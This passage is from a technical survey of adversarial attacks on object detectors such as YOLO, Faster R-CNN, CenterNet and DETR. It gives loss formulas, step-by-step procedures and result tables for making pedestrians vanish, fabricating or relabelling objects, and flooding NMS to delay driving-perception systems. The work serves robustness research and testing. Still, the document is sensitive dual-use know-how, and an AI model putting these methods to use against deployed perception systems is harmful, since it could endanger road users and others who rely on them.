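| YOLOv3-D, VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3-M, VOC | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3-D, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

Each attack took less than two seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 2080 SUPER graphics card. The near-zero scores depend on the implementation, since Nguyen and colleagues measured much smaller drops with their own version of TOG.

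Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) reran the attacks on SSD in *LipSSD*, and their results support the original finding. They used 50 iterations and an L2 budget of 3.0 on 300×300 images, which changes each value by only about 1.5/255 if spread evenly. The mAP of a standard SSD on VOC fell from 78.7% to 2.2% under vanishing, 1.9% under fabrication and 1.2% under mislabelling attacks.

The original paper also reports a universal perturbation that makes objects vanish, computed from 12,800 training images. It reduced YOLOv3-D's score on VOC from 83.43% to 14.16%, but SSD512's only from 79.83% to 46.17%. Computing the perturbation for YOLOv3-M took eight hours, and adding it to a new image took about a thousandth of a second.

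### Why a confident false box costs more

Vanishing and fabrication attacks can produce the same mAP, even though vanishing attacks lower recall by removing correct detections and fabrication attacks lower precision by adding false ones.

How much a false box lowers average precision depends on its rank. To compute average precision, the tester sorts all detections of a class by confidence and works down the list. Suppose the test images contain two cars, and the detector finds them with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A false car with a score of 0.3 comes after both real cars, so average precision stays at 1. If the false car scores 0.95, it comes first, and precision is 1/2 when the detector has found one car and 2/3 when it has found both. The usual interpolation assigns each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one, which gives an average precision of 0.67. Ten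 false cars at 0.95 reduce it to 2/12, or 0.17, while ten at 0.3 leave it at 1.

A driving system that brakes for any car with a score above 0.25 would brake for all ten of the low-scoring phantoms. A better test for fabrication therefore counts false boxes above the deployed system's threshold. Chow and colleagues' success rate for fabrication is weak for a different reason, because it counts any image where the number of detections rises as a success, even if the only new box is a duplicate around a real object.

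### Silencing every box on a pedestrian

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same object. Suppose three boxes on one pedestrian have scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61. On the clean image, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the first and deletes the others. If an attack lowers only the first score to 0.1, NMS keeps the second box instead and the pedestrian is still detected. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, call this detection regeneration. TOG counters it by summing the loss over all candidates before NMS.

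The form of the loss also affects how strongly the attack acts on each box. If objectness is a sigmoid of a raw score, as in YOLOv3, the gradient of $-\log(1-\hat{C})$ with respect to that score is $\hat{C}$. The gradient for a box at 0.99 is therefore about 50 times as large as for one at 0.02, and it shrinks as the attack suppresses the box. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses a simpler loss, the sum of the detection confidences over all output cells. For a sigmoid, the gradient of this loss with respect to each raw score is $\hat{C}(1-\hat{C})$, which is 0.0099 for the box at 0.99 and 0.0196 for the one at 0.02. The confident detection then has about half the influence of a box that the detector would already discard. A tester using this loss should check whether the surviving detections are the ones that started with very high confidence.

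Xu and colleagues tested vanishing attacks on YOLOv8s, using street scenes from BDD100K and a harder pedestrian dataset called EventPed. They gave PGD and TOG an L2 budget of 2.0 and up to 500 iterations. The number of iterations needed ranged from one to more than a hundred, depending on the image, so a test that stops after ten can make a detector look more robust than it is.

They also predicted the effort from the clean image. For a person whose box has confidence $s$, with a detection threshold of $\tau$, the margin is $g = \log s - \log \tau$. If $b$ is the length of the margin's gradient and $\kappa$ is its curvature in the steepest downhill direction, the estimated distance to the threshold is

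$$r = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

An image's score is the smallest $r$ among the people in it. On BDD100K, the rank correlation between this score and the number of iterations was 0.975 for PGD and 0.607 for TOG. Xu and colleagues attribute TOG's lower correlation partly to regeneration and to interactions between boxes. Giving more iterations to images with high scores raised PGD's success rate by 3.45 percentage points compared with dividing about the same total equally among the images.

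Their definition of success is lenient, however, because an image counts once one person disappears, even if the detector still finds everyone else. TOG's vanishing attack does not suit an attacker who wants to hide only one person, because its empty list erases every object. The general update allows a more selective attack, in which the attacker keeps the other objects on the list, leaves out the pedestrian, and lowers the full loss.

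Few studies have tested these goals on the newest YOLO models. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* tries to remove people from YOLO26's output, but it reconstructs image regions instead of adding a small bounded perturbation. Its results are therefore little guide to how well YOLO26 would withstand a TOG attack.

### Changing the label but keeping the box

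A mislabelling attack has to raise the score of a wrong class without changing the object's confidence or position. TOG does this by keeping the original boxes in its target detections, so the position and objectness terms of the loss penalise any box that moves or loses confidence.

An attack meant to change an object's class can still make the object disappear by accident. Suppose a detector gives a person an objectness of 0.9 and has a confidence threshold of 0.5. Halfway through the attack, the class probabilities might be 0.5 for "person" and 0.45 for "dog". The detector multiplies the higher probability by the objectness to get 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it outputs nothing. If the attack runs out of budget at this point, it has hidden the person instead of relabelling them.

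In Chow and colleagues' tests, changing an object's label to the most likely wrong class worked more reliably than changing it to the least likely class. With the least likely class as the target, almost every object lost its correct label, but fewer than 80% received the target label. A tester who measures only mAP would miss this, because mAP was usually lower with the least likely class.

Their success rate counts attacks that produce a box with the target label overlapping the original box sufficiently, even if the correct label remains. YOLOv3 scores each class separately, so after a successful attack it could still output both "person" and "dog" for the same object. For a stop sign, a tester should also check that the correct label has gone.

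Printed patches have similar side effects. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) used patches to change the traffic light states that YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 predicted. On two of its datasets, the detectors missed some lights and detected non-existent objects on the patch. A patch trained to make the detectors classify red arrows as green also caused errors on other types of green arrow.

### Creating an object in an empty scene

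An attacker can relabel a bird as a cat only if the detector already detects the bird. An empty road has no box to relabel, and the objectness loss does not let the attacker choose what appears.

TOG's fabrication loss also gives more weight to existing detections. Its gradient with respect to a candidate's raw score is again $\hat{C}$, so a real car at 0.99 gets 99 times the weight of a patch of road at 0.01, although raising the car's score creates no new detection. Cross-entropy has the same fault in segmentation attacks. Minimising $-\log \hat{C}$ for chosen empty candidates would reverse the weights, since its gradient has size $1-\hat{C}$. TOG still fabricates many boxes in ordinary photographs, probably because the empty candidates are so numerous that their small gradients add up.

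Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, avoid the output scores altogether. Their targeted feature space attack (TFA) copies an object's internal features from another picture, the guided image:

1. Run the detector on a guided image that contains, say, a cat, and save the features $v_i^g$ from each channel $i$ of an internal layer.
2. Give each channel a class weight $w_i^c$. This is the average gradient of the cat's confidence with respect to that channel, with negative values set to zero.
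3. Give each position a spatial weight $w_i^s = \max(v_i^g, 0)$, because features are usually stronger where there is an object.
4. Perturb the victim image so that its features $v_i^{adv}$ approach those of the cat, by lowering

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|w_i^c\, w_i^s \cdot (v_i^{adv} - v_i^g)\right|^2$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature map and $F$ is the number of channels. The weights keep the attack from copying the guided image's background. Without them, the average success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 42.1% to 26.3%.

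For comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted TOG and a related method, CAA, to raise the objectness and class scores of a chosen object. They attacked 1,000 images each from COCO and BDD100K, using 80 iterations and a budget of 16/255, twice the budget in the TOG tests. The table shows how often the detector reported the chosen object, averaged over eight classes for COCO and six for BDD100K.

| Detector and dataset | Adapted TOG | Adapted CAA | TFA |
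|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 17.2% | 21.6% | 42.1% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.2% | 26.9% | 99.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 60.9% | 69.4% | 90.5% |
| YOLOv5, BDD100K | 0.2% | 24.4% | 98.3% |

On YOLOv5, the adapted TOG almost always failed to find a perturbation where TFA had found one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raising objectness and class scores in the same output layer sent the attack in conflicting directions, but they did not test this explanation. The result applies to their adaptation, not to TOG's original fabrication attack.

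The perturbation budget mattered much more for Faster R-CNN than for YOLOv5. At 8/255, TFA succeeded on COCO 96.1% of the time against YOLOv5 but only 8.0% against Faster R-CNN. At 4/255, the rates were 48.3% and 0.8%. A universal version at 16/255 also worked on 200 new driving images, succeeding 97.4% of the time against YOLOv5 and 89.3% against Faster R-CNN.

TFA needs no existing detection, but its success rates were not measured separately on empty scenes. The attacked images were random samples from the two datasets, and most such images contain objects. Other attacks produce phantom boxes by defeating NMS, but they do not copy a chosen object into the scene.

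### Hiding an object by changing its outline

TOG and TFA make small changes across the whole image. ASC, introduced in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), changes only a few pixels, but by as much as necessary. In the COCO tests, it limits the number of changed pixels to 5% of the object's area.

ASC takes the object's outline from a segmentation model or a hand-drawn contour. It then changes the colours of the outline pixels by gradient steps that raise the probability of "background", limited only by the valid colour range. If the detector still finds the object, an optimised version also samples pixels around the outline and repeats the attack.

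The table shows how often nine detectors still found the target person in 1,000 attacked COCO images. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. The square patch and the scattered pixels had the same limit on how many pixels could be altered. The scattered pixels come from PGD₀, which was designed to attack classifiers and chooses pixels anywhere in the image.

| Detector | Type | Clean | Square patch | Scattered pixels | Fixed outline | Optimised outline |
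|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | One-stage | 95.6% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| YOLOv3 | One-stage | 92.1% | 11.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| YOLOX | One-stage | 99.4% | 25.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 98.3% | 85.0% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 98.9% | 88.7% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin backbone | Two-stage | 99.6% | 81.7% | 22.4% | 24.4% | 10.7% |
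| DETR | Transformer | 99.6% | 94.5% | 21.8% | 25.3% | 5.2% |
| DAB-DETR | Transformer | 98.5% | 74.7% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 97.3% | 67.1% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

DETR still found 94.5% of the people when attacked with a square patch, compared with 5.2% under the optimised outline attack of the same size. A square patch's failure against DETR is therefore poor evidence that DETR can withstand changes to a small number of pixels.

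The results are weaker evidence that outlines are especially effective. Scattered pixels did about as well as the fixed outline on people, and on other objects they did better on seven of the nine detectors. Much of the advantage over a patch may come from spreading the changes out. The optimised version also gets another attempt on every image where the fixed outline fails, which raises its score.

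The detector's structure also affects which score an attacker should target when only a few pixels can be changed. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) argues that lowering class scores alone may not hide an object from YOLOv5, because that detector relies on objectness. It also argues that lowering objectness alone may not be enough against Faster R-CNN, because a second stage classifies the proposals. However, TOG's vanishing attack reduced Faster R-CNN to 0.14% mAP using only the objectness loss, so this second limit may apply more to patches than to perturbations of the whole image.

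## Fitting the attack to region proposals and to anchor-free detectors

A two-stage detector classifies only the boxes that its first stage passes on. If an attacker ruins those region proposals, even an accurate second stage has to work with bad boxes. DAG changes the second stage's class scores but not the first stage's scores. Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP), from 2018, attacks the region proposal network directly.

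The damage can spread to every task that depends on the proposals. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage model, also performs instance segmentation, drawing a separate mask for each object. If the proposal for a pedestrian lies mostly on the road, the model predicts the class, final box and mask from the wrong part of the image.

### Lowering the scores and moving the boxes

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attack only "positive" proposals, those with an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and an objectness above 0.4. The label loss lowers their objectness scores $s_j$:

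$$L_{label} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \log s_j$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 for a positive proposal and 0 for any other. The shape loss pushes the boxes out of place:

$$L_{shape} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \sum_{k \in \{x,y,w,h\}} \left(\Delta_j^{(k)} - \tau\right)^2$$

The four $\Delta$ values are the network's corrections to an anchor's position and size, and the target $\tau$ is 100,000 for all of them. A horizontal correction of 1 moves the box by one anchor width, so no box can get near this target. The target only serves to push boxes right and down and make them larger. For an anchor 100 pixels wide, raising the horizontal correction by 0.5 moves the box 50 pixels, which reduces its IoU with its old position to 50/150, or 0.33.

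Lowering the scores alone may not be enough, because Faster R-CNN passes its 300 highest-ranked proposals to the second stage whatever their scores. A proposal whose score falls to 0.39 drops out of the label loss, but it still reaches the second stage unless 300 others outrank it. Moving the proposal's box harms detection even when the proposal gets through.

The balance between the two loss terms needs checking before anyone reimplements the attack. For a sigmoid score, the label loss has a gradient of $1-s_j$ with respect to the raw score, which is at most 0.6 for a positive proposal and only 0.01 for a proposal scored 0.99. The shape loss has a gradient of about 200,000 for each correction. Li and colleagues give no weights for the two terms, and if the code adds them without weights, the label loss has almost no influence.

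At each step, the attack scales the combined gradient to an L2 length of 30, subtracts it from the image and clips the result to 0–255. It stops after 210 steps, when no positive proposals remain, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls below 30 decibels. The PSNR limit corresponds to a root-mean-square brightness change of about 8/255 but does not cap the change to any single pixel.

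### Do detectors with a proposal network fail together?

Li and colleagues argue that attacking proposal networks should work without knowledge of the rest of the model, because most two-stage models rely on a few standard ones. They computed perturbations on the proposal networks of five Faster R-CNN models and tested them on 3,000 COCO images. The table gives mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. R-FCN is another two-stage detector, and FCIS is an instance segmentation model.

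| Model tested | Clean | Perturbation from its own network | Strongest perturbation from another network | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 34.8 | 26.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 47.9 | 31.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 55.5 | 41.4 |
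| R-FCN | 60.1 | – | 52.0 | 47.0 |
| FCIS | 61.0 | – | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 60.3 | – | 51.0 | 43.6 |

A perturbation made using a Faster R-CNN model's own proposal network removed 73–91% of the model's mAP, while one made using another Faster R-CNN's removed 4–26%. The five models' proposal networks share a design but have different weights and take features from different backbones. The shared design was not enough for the perturbations to transfer well between models.

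Li and colleagues added the five perturbations together and halved the sum, which helped against models the attacker did not have. If the five were equally large and unrelated, the L2 norm of the result would be only about 12% larger than that of a single perturbation, so size alone probably does not explain the gain.

Perturbations computed on a detector with a proposal network can also work against detectors without one. In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN with several attacks. DAG's perturbations lowered the mAP of FCOS, which has no proposal network, from 54.0% to 10.6%, and that of DetectoRS, which has one, from 61.0% to 27.6%. Every other attack in the comparison also did more damage to FCOS than to DetectoRS.

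Winter and colleagues found a similar pattern with OSFD, an attack that distorts a detector's internal features. Perturbations made on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the mAP of FCOS by 96.7% and that of DETR by 93.4%. Both detectors also use ResNet-50. The mAP of a Mask R-CNN, which has a proposal network like Faster R-CNN but used a transformer backbone, fell by 77.6%. These attacks do not isolate the effect of the proposal network, and the detectors differ in other ways, but a shared backbone seems to be a better predictor of whether an attack transfers than a shared proposal network.

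An attacker can also make a universal perturbation for the proposal stage, as *G-UAP* (2019) does. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this perturbation lowers the network's foreground confidence and raises its background confidence, so that the network mistakes objects for background.

### Why suppressing the peak fails

CenterNet, an anchor-free detector, has no region proposals to attack. For each class, it outputs a heat map, which is a coarse grid of scores between 0 and 1 for how likely each position is to be an object's centre. A position becomes a detection if its score is at least as high as those of its eight neighbours and passes a threshold. Other outputs give the size of the box.

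CenterNet still detected the same objects after Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Category-wise Attack*, attacked the detected positions and confirmed that all of them had changed class.

The table illustrates why, using example "person" scores along one row of a heat map, where neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart in the image. The rows above and below have lower scores, and the detection threshold is 0.3.

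| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.06 | 0.27 | **0.82** | 0.34 | 0.08 | Person at 3 |
| Only the peak attacked | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 | **0.34** | 0.08 | Person at 4 |
| All scores above 0.1 attacked | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Nobody |

In the clean image, position 4 is already above the threshold, but its higher-scoring neighbour keeps it from being a peak. Once the attack removes that neighbour, position 4 becomes the detection without any change to its own score. If the person's box is 60 pixels wide and keeps its size, the new box is 4 pixels too far to the right and has an IoU of 56/64, or 0.88, with the old one, so an mAP test would count it as correct. A rise of only 0.04 in the score at position 2 would make it a second detection.

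New peaks can also appear further away. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, CenterNet no longer detected the centre of a person and instead detected the top and bottom halves as two people. A box that covers exactly half of a person has an IoU of 0.5 with the full box, so small differences determine whether it counts as correct.

### Attacking every candidate pixel of a class

The category-wise attack therefore targets every heat-map pixel with a score above 0.1, even if the detector would not report it. In the follow-up paper, *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021), Liao and colleagues call the extra targets "runner-up pixels". With $P_k$ as the set of target pixels for class $C_k$, the attack looks for the smallest perturbation $r$ that changes them all:

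$$\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_n f_n(x+r, p) \neq C_k \quad \text{for every } p \in P_k \text{ and every detected class}$$

The score of class $n$ at pixel $p$ is $f_n$. This problem is close to DAG's, except that the recognition targets are heat-map pixels instead of proposals.

The dense version, DCA, changes nearly every image pixel slightly:

1. For each class in the image, add up the cross-entropy at its target pixels and compute the gradient $r_j$.
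2. Divide each class's gradient by its largest entry, so that twenty people do not drown out one dog.
3. Add the classes together and take a step along the sign:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{\epsilon_D}{M_D}\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_j \frac{r_j}{\|r_j\|_\infty}\right)$$

4. Recompute the heat map, drop the targets that the attack has suppressed, and repeat.

With at most $M_D$ steps of size $\epsilon_D/M_D$, no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon_D$.

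According to the text, the attack drops a target when its score falls below 0.1, but in the pseudocode it does so when another class scores higher. The score test is safer for a reimplementation because CenterNet has a separate heat map for each class, so a pixel with 0.7 for "dog" and 0.6 for "person" could still produce both detections. Unlike DAG, the pseudocode never restores a dropped target.

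The sparse version, SCA, changes fewer pixels, each by a larger amount. It starts with the class with the highest total score and finds a dense perturbation that suppresses that class's targets. It then approximates the decision boundary near the resulting image as a flat surface and uses a linear solver to reach that surface while changing as few pixels as possible. It repeats these steps until no targets remain.

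The table shows the white-box results for CenterNet with two backbones.

| Backbone and dataset | Clean mAP | Dense attack | Time per image | Sparse attack | Time per image | Pixels changed by sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, VOC | 67% | 7% | 0.3 s | 6% | 20.1 s | 0.22% |
| DLA-34, VOC | 77% | 5% | 0.7 s | 11% | 91.5 s | 0.27% |
| ResNet-18, COCO | 29% | 0.2% | 1.5 s | 2.7% | 50.4 s | 0.39% |
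| DLA-34, COCO | 37% | 0.2% | 2.4 s | 3.0% | 216 s | 0.65% |

The dense attack is more practical than the sparse one because it is up to 130 times as fast. The pixel counts for the sparse attack are also doubtful. Liao and colleagues print the share of changed pixels for 18 example images, all between 2% and 12%, which is well above the averages in the table.

They also saved the attacked images as JPEG files and tested whether the attacks transferred to other models. On VOC, perturbations computed on the DLA-34 model reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 71% to 53% with the dense attack and to 44% with the sparse one. DAG's perturbations, computed on Faster R-CNN, reduced the DLA-34 model's mAP only from 77% to 75%.

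That comparison is of limited use because DAG's perturbations had lost most of their effect to JPEG compression before the transfer test began. After compression, they reduced mAP only to 60% even on Faster R-CNN itself, compared with 5% in the uncompressed test that Liao and colleagues cite. The dense perturbations were also nearly twice as large by root-mean-square size (0.0051 against 0.0028).

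*Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023), a later extension of this work, states that attacks designed for anchor-based detectors do not work well on anchor-free ones. An attacker does need a new list of targets to compute the perturbation on an anchor-free model. But having no anchors does not protect a detector from perturbations computed on another model. In the FCOS result above, DAG's perturbations from Faster R-CNN left FCOS with an mAP of 10.6%.

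### What changes for FCOS and YOLOX

FCOS predicts boxes from many positions on an object, not only its centre. An object 160 pixels square covers 100 positions on a feature grid with one position every 16 pixels, and many of them may produce a usable box. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoors planted during training, notes that suppressing one prediction has less effect on FCOS and Faster R-CNN because they match several predictions to each object in training.

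FCOS also has no objectness score for a TOG-style vanishing attack to lower. Nguyen and colleagues note that attackers use the class confidence instead for such detectors. The attacker therefore has to lower the object's class score at every position that could produce a box. The attacker could also target the centre-ness value, which scales the class score. Lowering it everywhere would reduce the scores of all the boxes, while raising it at the object's edge could let a badly placed box suppress a better one.

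YOLOX has no anchors either, but it keeps a separate objectness score, so TOG's vanishing loss still applies, summed over grid positions instead of anchors. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) supports attacking the objectness loss first, since this was much more effective than attacking the class or box loss on two sets of traffic images.

YOLOX's full training loss is harder to use because, during training, YOLOX matches candidates to each object according to its current predictions. If the attack recomputes the matches at every step, a candidate can drop out of the class and box losses as its prediction gets worse, and another takes its place. If the attack keeps the original matches, it can miss a new detection nearby, as in the heat-map example.

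### One loss for every detector

LGP, the attack that Li, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids these differences by working only with the detector's raw outputs before NMS. It aims to hide every object:

1. For each real object, select ten candidate boxes, the five with the highest IoU and the five with the highest class scores.
2. At every iteration, find the current outputs that best match those candidates. If a neighbouring box takes over, the attack follows it.
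3. Push each box towards the wrong size, away from the object and towards the "background" class.
4. Penalise visible changes to the image, but less so near the centres of objects that the detector still finds.

The location loss for a candidate $b_n$ and its real object $b_n^{gt}$ is

$$L_{loc} = \mathrm{IoU}(b_n, b_n^{gt}) - d(o_n, o_n^{gt})$$

where $d$ measures the distance between their centres $o_n$ and $o_n^{gt}$. Lowering this loss reduces the overlap and moves the centres apart. The shape loss pulls the box's width and height towards a tenth of their values on COCO.

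The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for the eight COCO detectors, after 50 iterations with the same settings.

| Detector | Type | Clean | LGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 51.0% | 1.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN | Two-stage | 51.3% | 0.8% |
| SABL Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Two-stage, learned proposals | 47.6% | 10.4% |
| RepPoints | One-stage | 49.0% | 5.0% |
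| TOOD | One-stage | 51.8% | 5.9% |
| VFNet | One-stage | 51.3% | 11.2% |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 60.7% | 12.3% |

Li, Xu and colleagues' attack was much stronger when it targeted the box as well as the class. On Faster R-CNN, the class loss alone left an mAP of 10.2%. Adding the shape loss reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the location loss reduced it to 2.4%. The changes to the image also became more noticeable as they added losses, so part of the gain may come from a larger perturbation.

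The first drawback of this generality is the lack of a fixed budget. LGP penalises visible changes but doesn't limit the change to any pixel value, so its results cannot support a claim such as "robust at 8/255". On Faster R-CNN, LGP lowered mAP to 1.5%, compared with 8.0% for PGD at 3/255, and its images scored slightly better on a measure of image quality.

LGP is also slow on one-stage detectors, because it sorts through thousands of candidates at each iteration. It took 3.6 seconds per image on Faster R-CNN and 21.3 seconds on RepPoints. CWA, a class-weighted attack from 2021, reduced RepPoints to 2.4% in 8.3 seconds, so the generic LGP was both slower and weaker on that detector.

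The settings also depend partly on the dataset and detector. On DOTA, a dataset of aerial images, the shape loss enlarges boxes threefold instead of shrinking them, and the form of the class loss depends on whether the detector has a background score. On a DOTA detector called RoI Transformer, the standard settings left an mAP of 20.8%. Selecting 50 high-overlap candidates per object instead of five reduced it to 9.0%. Testing with only the standard settings would have overestimated that detector's robustness.

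*ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing camouflage patterns on simulated objects, still uses separate losses for DETR, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN. For DETR and YOLOv11, it applies the loss only to the single best-scoring prediction. In a digital attack, the tester would have to select that prediction again at every step, or the next-best one could replace the suppressed detection.

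## Flooding a detector with phantom boxes

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes duplicate boxes only if they overlap, and it takes longer when there are more of them. An attacker can therefore fill the output with false boxes that don't overlap, or delay the output by giving NMS more boxes to process. TOG's fabrication attack also adds boxes by raising objectness, but it does nothing to keep NMS from deleting them.

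### How NMS decides what to delete

With its usual settings, YOLOv5 discards every candidate with a confidence below 0.25. NMS then goes through the rest from highest to lowest confidence and deletes any box whose IoU with an already kept box of the same class exceeds 0.45.

Suppose two boxes on the same car are 100 pixels square, and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82 and NMS deletes the lower-scoring one. If an attack shrinks both to a width of 8 pixels without moving their centres, they end up 2 pixels apart, so NMS keeps both and the detector reports two cars.

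NMS needs the most comparisons when no boxes overlap. With 100 boxes, it compares the first with the other 99, the second with 98, and so on, for a total of 4,950 comparisons. With 10,000 boxes, the total is about 50 million.

### Daedalus shrinks the boxes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, attacked YOLOv3, which produces 10,647 candidates for a 416×416 image. For the $n$ candidates of a chosen class, the attack lowers

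$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(c_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The first term gets the box past the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks it. If the attacker chooses several classes, the attack averages the loss over them.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tried to separate the boxes, either by lowering the IoU of every pair or by pushing their centres apart as they shrank. In a test on ten images, neither worked as well as shrinking alone. When the loss had to fall by 70%, shrinking alone succeeded on seven images, shrinking and separating on four, and lowering the IoU on two. The comparison is rough because each attack had to reduce a different loss. Shrinking alone was also the fastest, but it took 22 minutes per image.

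On COCO images, at least 90% of the detector's boxes were false even at Daedalus's weakest setting, and the share reached 99.9% at stronger ones. The detector's mAP fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%. Daedalus has no fixed perturbation budget and instead searches for a small perturbation that lowers the loss by the required amount. The average distortion was 19 times as large for a 70% reduction as for a 30% reduction.

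The attack also defeated soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Boxes that do not overlap keep their scores under either method.

### When the wrong box wins

NMS ranks boxes by class confidence, which does not measure how well they fit the object. *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection* (2018) shows that, even on ordinary images, NMS can delete a well-placed box because a worse-placed one has a higher score. ShiftAttack exploits this by making a badly placed box outrank the well-placed one.

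Suppose one candidate box scores 0.9 and fits a 100-pixel-square object exactly, while another of the same size scores 0.6 and is 30 pixels too far right. Their IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. If the attack raises the second score to 0.95, NMS keeps the misplaced box and deletes the accurate one.

Changing the ranking can move the box only a limited distance. A candidate 40 pixels away has an IoU of 0.43 with the good box, which is below the NMS threshold, so NMS would keep both. To move the detection further, the attacker must also change the box coordinates or suppress the good box's score.

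The box that is 30 pixels off still counts as correct in an mAP test at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so the damage is easy to miss. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), which shifts boxes with patches, uses the stricter criterion that no box of the correct class may have an IoU of 0.5 or more. But an object that vanishes also meets this criterion, so a tester should count missing and misplaced boxes separately.

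### Phantom Sponges adds boxes and tries to keep the real ones

Daedalus was designed to cause errors. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, set out to cause delay, using one universal perturbation for a whole video stream. They also wanted the detector to keep finding the real objects, so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. The perturbation lowers a weighted sum of three losses, $\lambda_1 L_{count} + \lambda_2 L_{area} + \lambda_3 L_{keep}$, averaged over the training images:

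$$L_{count} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i:\,s_i < 0.25}(0.25 - s_i), \qquad L_{area} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} w_i h_i$$

$$L_{keep} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D}\left(1 - \max_{k \in D'} \mathrm{IoU}(b_j, b_k)\right)$$

$C$ is the set of all candidates, $s_i$ is a candidate's confidence for the target class (here "car"), and $F$ is the set of candidates that pass the confidence threshold. $D$ and $D'$ are the final detections on the clean and attacked images. $L_{count}$ pushes more candidates over the threshold and has no effect on them once they pass it. $L_{area}$ shrinks the boxes of candidates that have passed, and $L_{keep}$ penalises the loss of an original detection.

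Some versions of NMS compare only boxes of the same class, so phantoms spread over many classes would require far fewer comparisons than phantoms in the single target class.

Shapira and colleagues trained the perturbation on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others, using the small YOLOv5s model and an Nvidia Quadro T1000 graphics card. The table shows averages for driving images from BDD and general photographs from PASCAL VOC. The L2 budget of 30 would change each colour value by about 7/255 if spread evenly over a 640×640 colour image, and the budget of 70 would change each by about 16/255.

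| Images | Perturbation | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| BDD | L2 budget 30, keeps objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| BDD | L2 budget 70, ignores objects | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |
| PASCAL VOC | None | 50 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| PASCAL VOC | L2 budget 30, keeps objects | 3,000 | 5.4 ms | 72% |
| PASCAL VOC | L2 budget 70, ignores objects | 18,200 | 32.6 ms | 3.7% |

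Random noise of the same size caused no delay. Keeping the real objects was easier on driving images because the objects tend to appear in similar places, so the phantoms can go at the sides.

On video, Phantom Sponges cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second, using a perturbation that was not designed to preserve detections of real objects. The less conspicuous version increased total processing time by 45%. The drop in frame rate and the preserved detections are therefore results from two different perturbations.

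### The number of candidates matters more than their size

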